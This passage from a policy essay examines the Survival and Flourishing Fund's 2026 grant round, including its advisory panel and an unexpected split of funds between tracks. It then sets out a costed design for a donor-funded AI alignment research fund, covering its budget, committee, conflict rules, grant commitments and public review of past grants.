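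The operator can also refuse to arrange a grant that recommenders want. In 2026 it asked a panel of outside organisations for their views on 30 to 35 proposals. The panel's role was only to advise, but early messages wrongly told recommenders that it could approve or veto grants, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Nine organisations took part, and five have not agreed to be named. The operator had invited groups that it had worked with or recommended for funding. One of the four named members, the research group FAR.AI, lists SFF among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

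There is no evidence that any member of the panel misused its position. But a rejected applicant can't find out whether a competitor advised against the grant. This problem was worse in the American cancer virus programme, whose contractors helped to judge their own work. The operator's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the 2026 process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from evaluators, and that some recommended applications got no grant. In October SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

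The split between tracks was also unexpected. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* said the main track would distribute $10 million to $20 million, more than either of the two specialised tracks, on freedom and fairness. The main track distributed $13.5 million, while the freedom track, estimated at $2 million to $4 million, distributed $31.2 million. A second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had joined and nearly doubled the size of the round. The two funders may divide their own money this way, but donors would be right to leave a public fund that raised money for one purpose and spent half of it on another.

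### A fund with $20 million a year

If 133,000 people gave an average of $150 a year to a new fund for alignment research, the fund would raise about $20 million a year. The costs below are assumptions, except for the fundraising rate, which is Cancer Research UK's.

| Use of the money | $ million |
|---|---|
| Fundraising, at 25% of income | 5.00 |
| Five staff | 1.00 |
| Committee and outside reviewers | 0.30 |
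| Audit, legal advice and conflict checks | 0.25 |
| Publishing grants and reviewing old ones | 0.35 |
| Reserve for running costs, first year only | 1.10 |
| Research grants | 12.00 |
| Total | 20.00 |

Donors would elect five of the nine board members. Once a year the board would set broad priorities, such as spending at least $3 million on theory, but it could not pick grants. Seven researchers and two donors, chosen by lot from volunteers, would pick them. The two donors could not outvote the scientists, but they could insist on an explanation they understood. Donors would have less control than patients and parents have at AFM, but few people who give $150 to an AI charity would study the science as AFM's families do.

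A $1 million round run by another funder, grantmaking.ai, drew 581 applications, so suppose 600 people apply to this fund and the staff narrow them down to 120. If three committee members spend two hours each on every proposal, and all nine meet for four eight-hour days, the committee will work about 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour that costs $150,000, and two outside reviews of each proposal at $600 each cost nearly as much again. Each member would work about 112 hours a year, almost four times what SFF asked for. Finding these people may be harder than paying them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that most of the new money for AI safety depends on a tiny number of people able to vet projects.

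Every gift would go into one pool. The fund would lose donors who wanted to sponsor a particular laboratory, but the committee could pay for theory with money that a striking demonstration had helped to raise. The fund would not campaign, but a separate organisation with its own board and bank account could ask the same donors for campaign money. If three in ten donors moved their gifts there, the research fund would lose $6 million a year. That is a large loss, but the remaining donors would know that their money was paying for research and not campaigning.

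The fund would promise only money it already held, to avoid cuts like those of 2020. If it awarded half of its $12 million each year as one-year grants and half as three-year grants, it would pay out $8 million in the first year, $10 million in the second and $12 million from the third. From then on it would hold $6 million for work it had promised, so it could still pay every researcher in full if every donor left. But $6 million of research would happen later than it could have, and anyone who expects the decisive years to come before 2030 may reasonably think that too cautious.

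A committee that meets four times a year is also slow, so the staff could have $1 million of the grant money for requests below $50,000. One staff member and one committee member would approve each request. That would be no stricter than Coefficient's normal procedure, but a mistake would cost much less.

The conflict rules would keep some of the best-informed people from voting. No committee member could vote on a grant to an employer, a recent collaborator or a direct competitor, and nobody who worked for an AI company or owned shares in one could vote at all. Company researchers could still write signed reviews. Reviewers would also have to say whether a company could use the results to make AI more capable without making it safer. Reviewers will often disagree about this, but the committee would at least have to discuss it.

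The fund would take no money from AI companies, and no donor could supply more than 20 per cent of its income. With $20 million from the public, it could accept at most $5 million from one person, which would be 20 per cent of the $25 million total. If someone offered $10 million, the amount Moskovitz gave MIRI, the fund would have to turn down half.

Donors would see each grant's amount, the reasons for it in plain words, what the researcher expected to finish and by when, how the vote went, and who had stood aside. A year later they would see what came of the grant. Parts of this already exist. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million with the reasoning behind them. Funders who join the platform described in *Lightcone Commons* can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing money. A public fund would have to leave out the names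 of unsuccessful applicants and any details that could help someone misuse AI. Reviewers may also be less frank if they know donors will read their comments, and SFF keeps its panel members' individual answers private for this reason.

Each year an outside researcher would review ten old grants, chosen at random so that the fund couldn't pick its successes. Each review would cost about $20,000. Some grants would have achieved nothing, and the fund would have to say so in its fundraising letters. Some donors would probably leave. The reviews are still the safeguard most worth paying for, since donors have no trial result to rely on.

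The committee, reviews, audits and conflict checks would cost a modest $900,000 a year, or 4.5 per cent of income. But the rules can't guarantee that the committee will think differently from the funders it is meant to balance. Lightcone Commons was set up as a new platform, yet its fifteen evaluators include the head of the Transformative AI Fund and people who ran the Long-Term Future Fund. A public fund that hired from the same circle would probably make many of the same choices. It would do better to fill several of the seven research seats with scientists from outside AI safety, such as statisticians or security researchers, even though they would need a year to learn the field.
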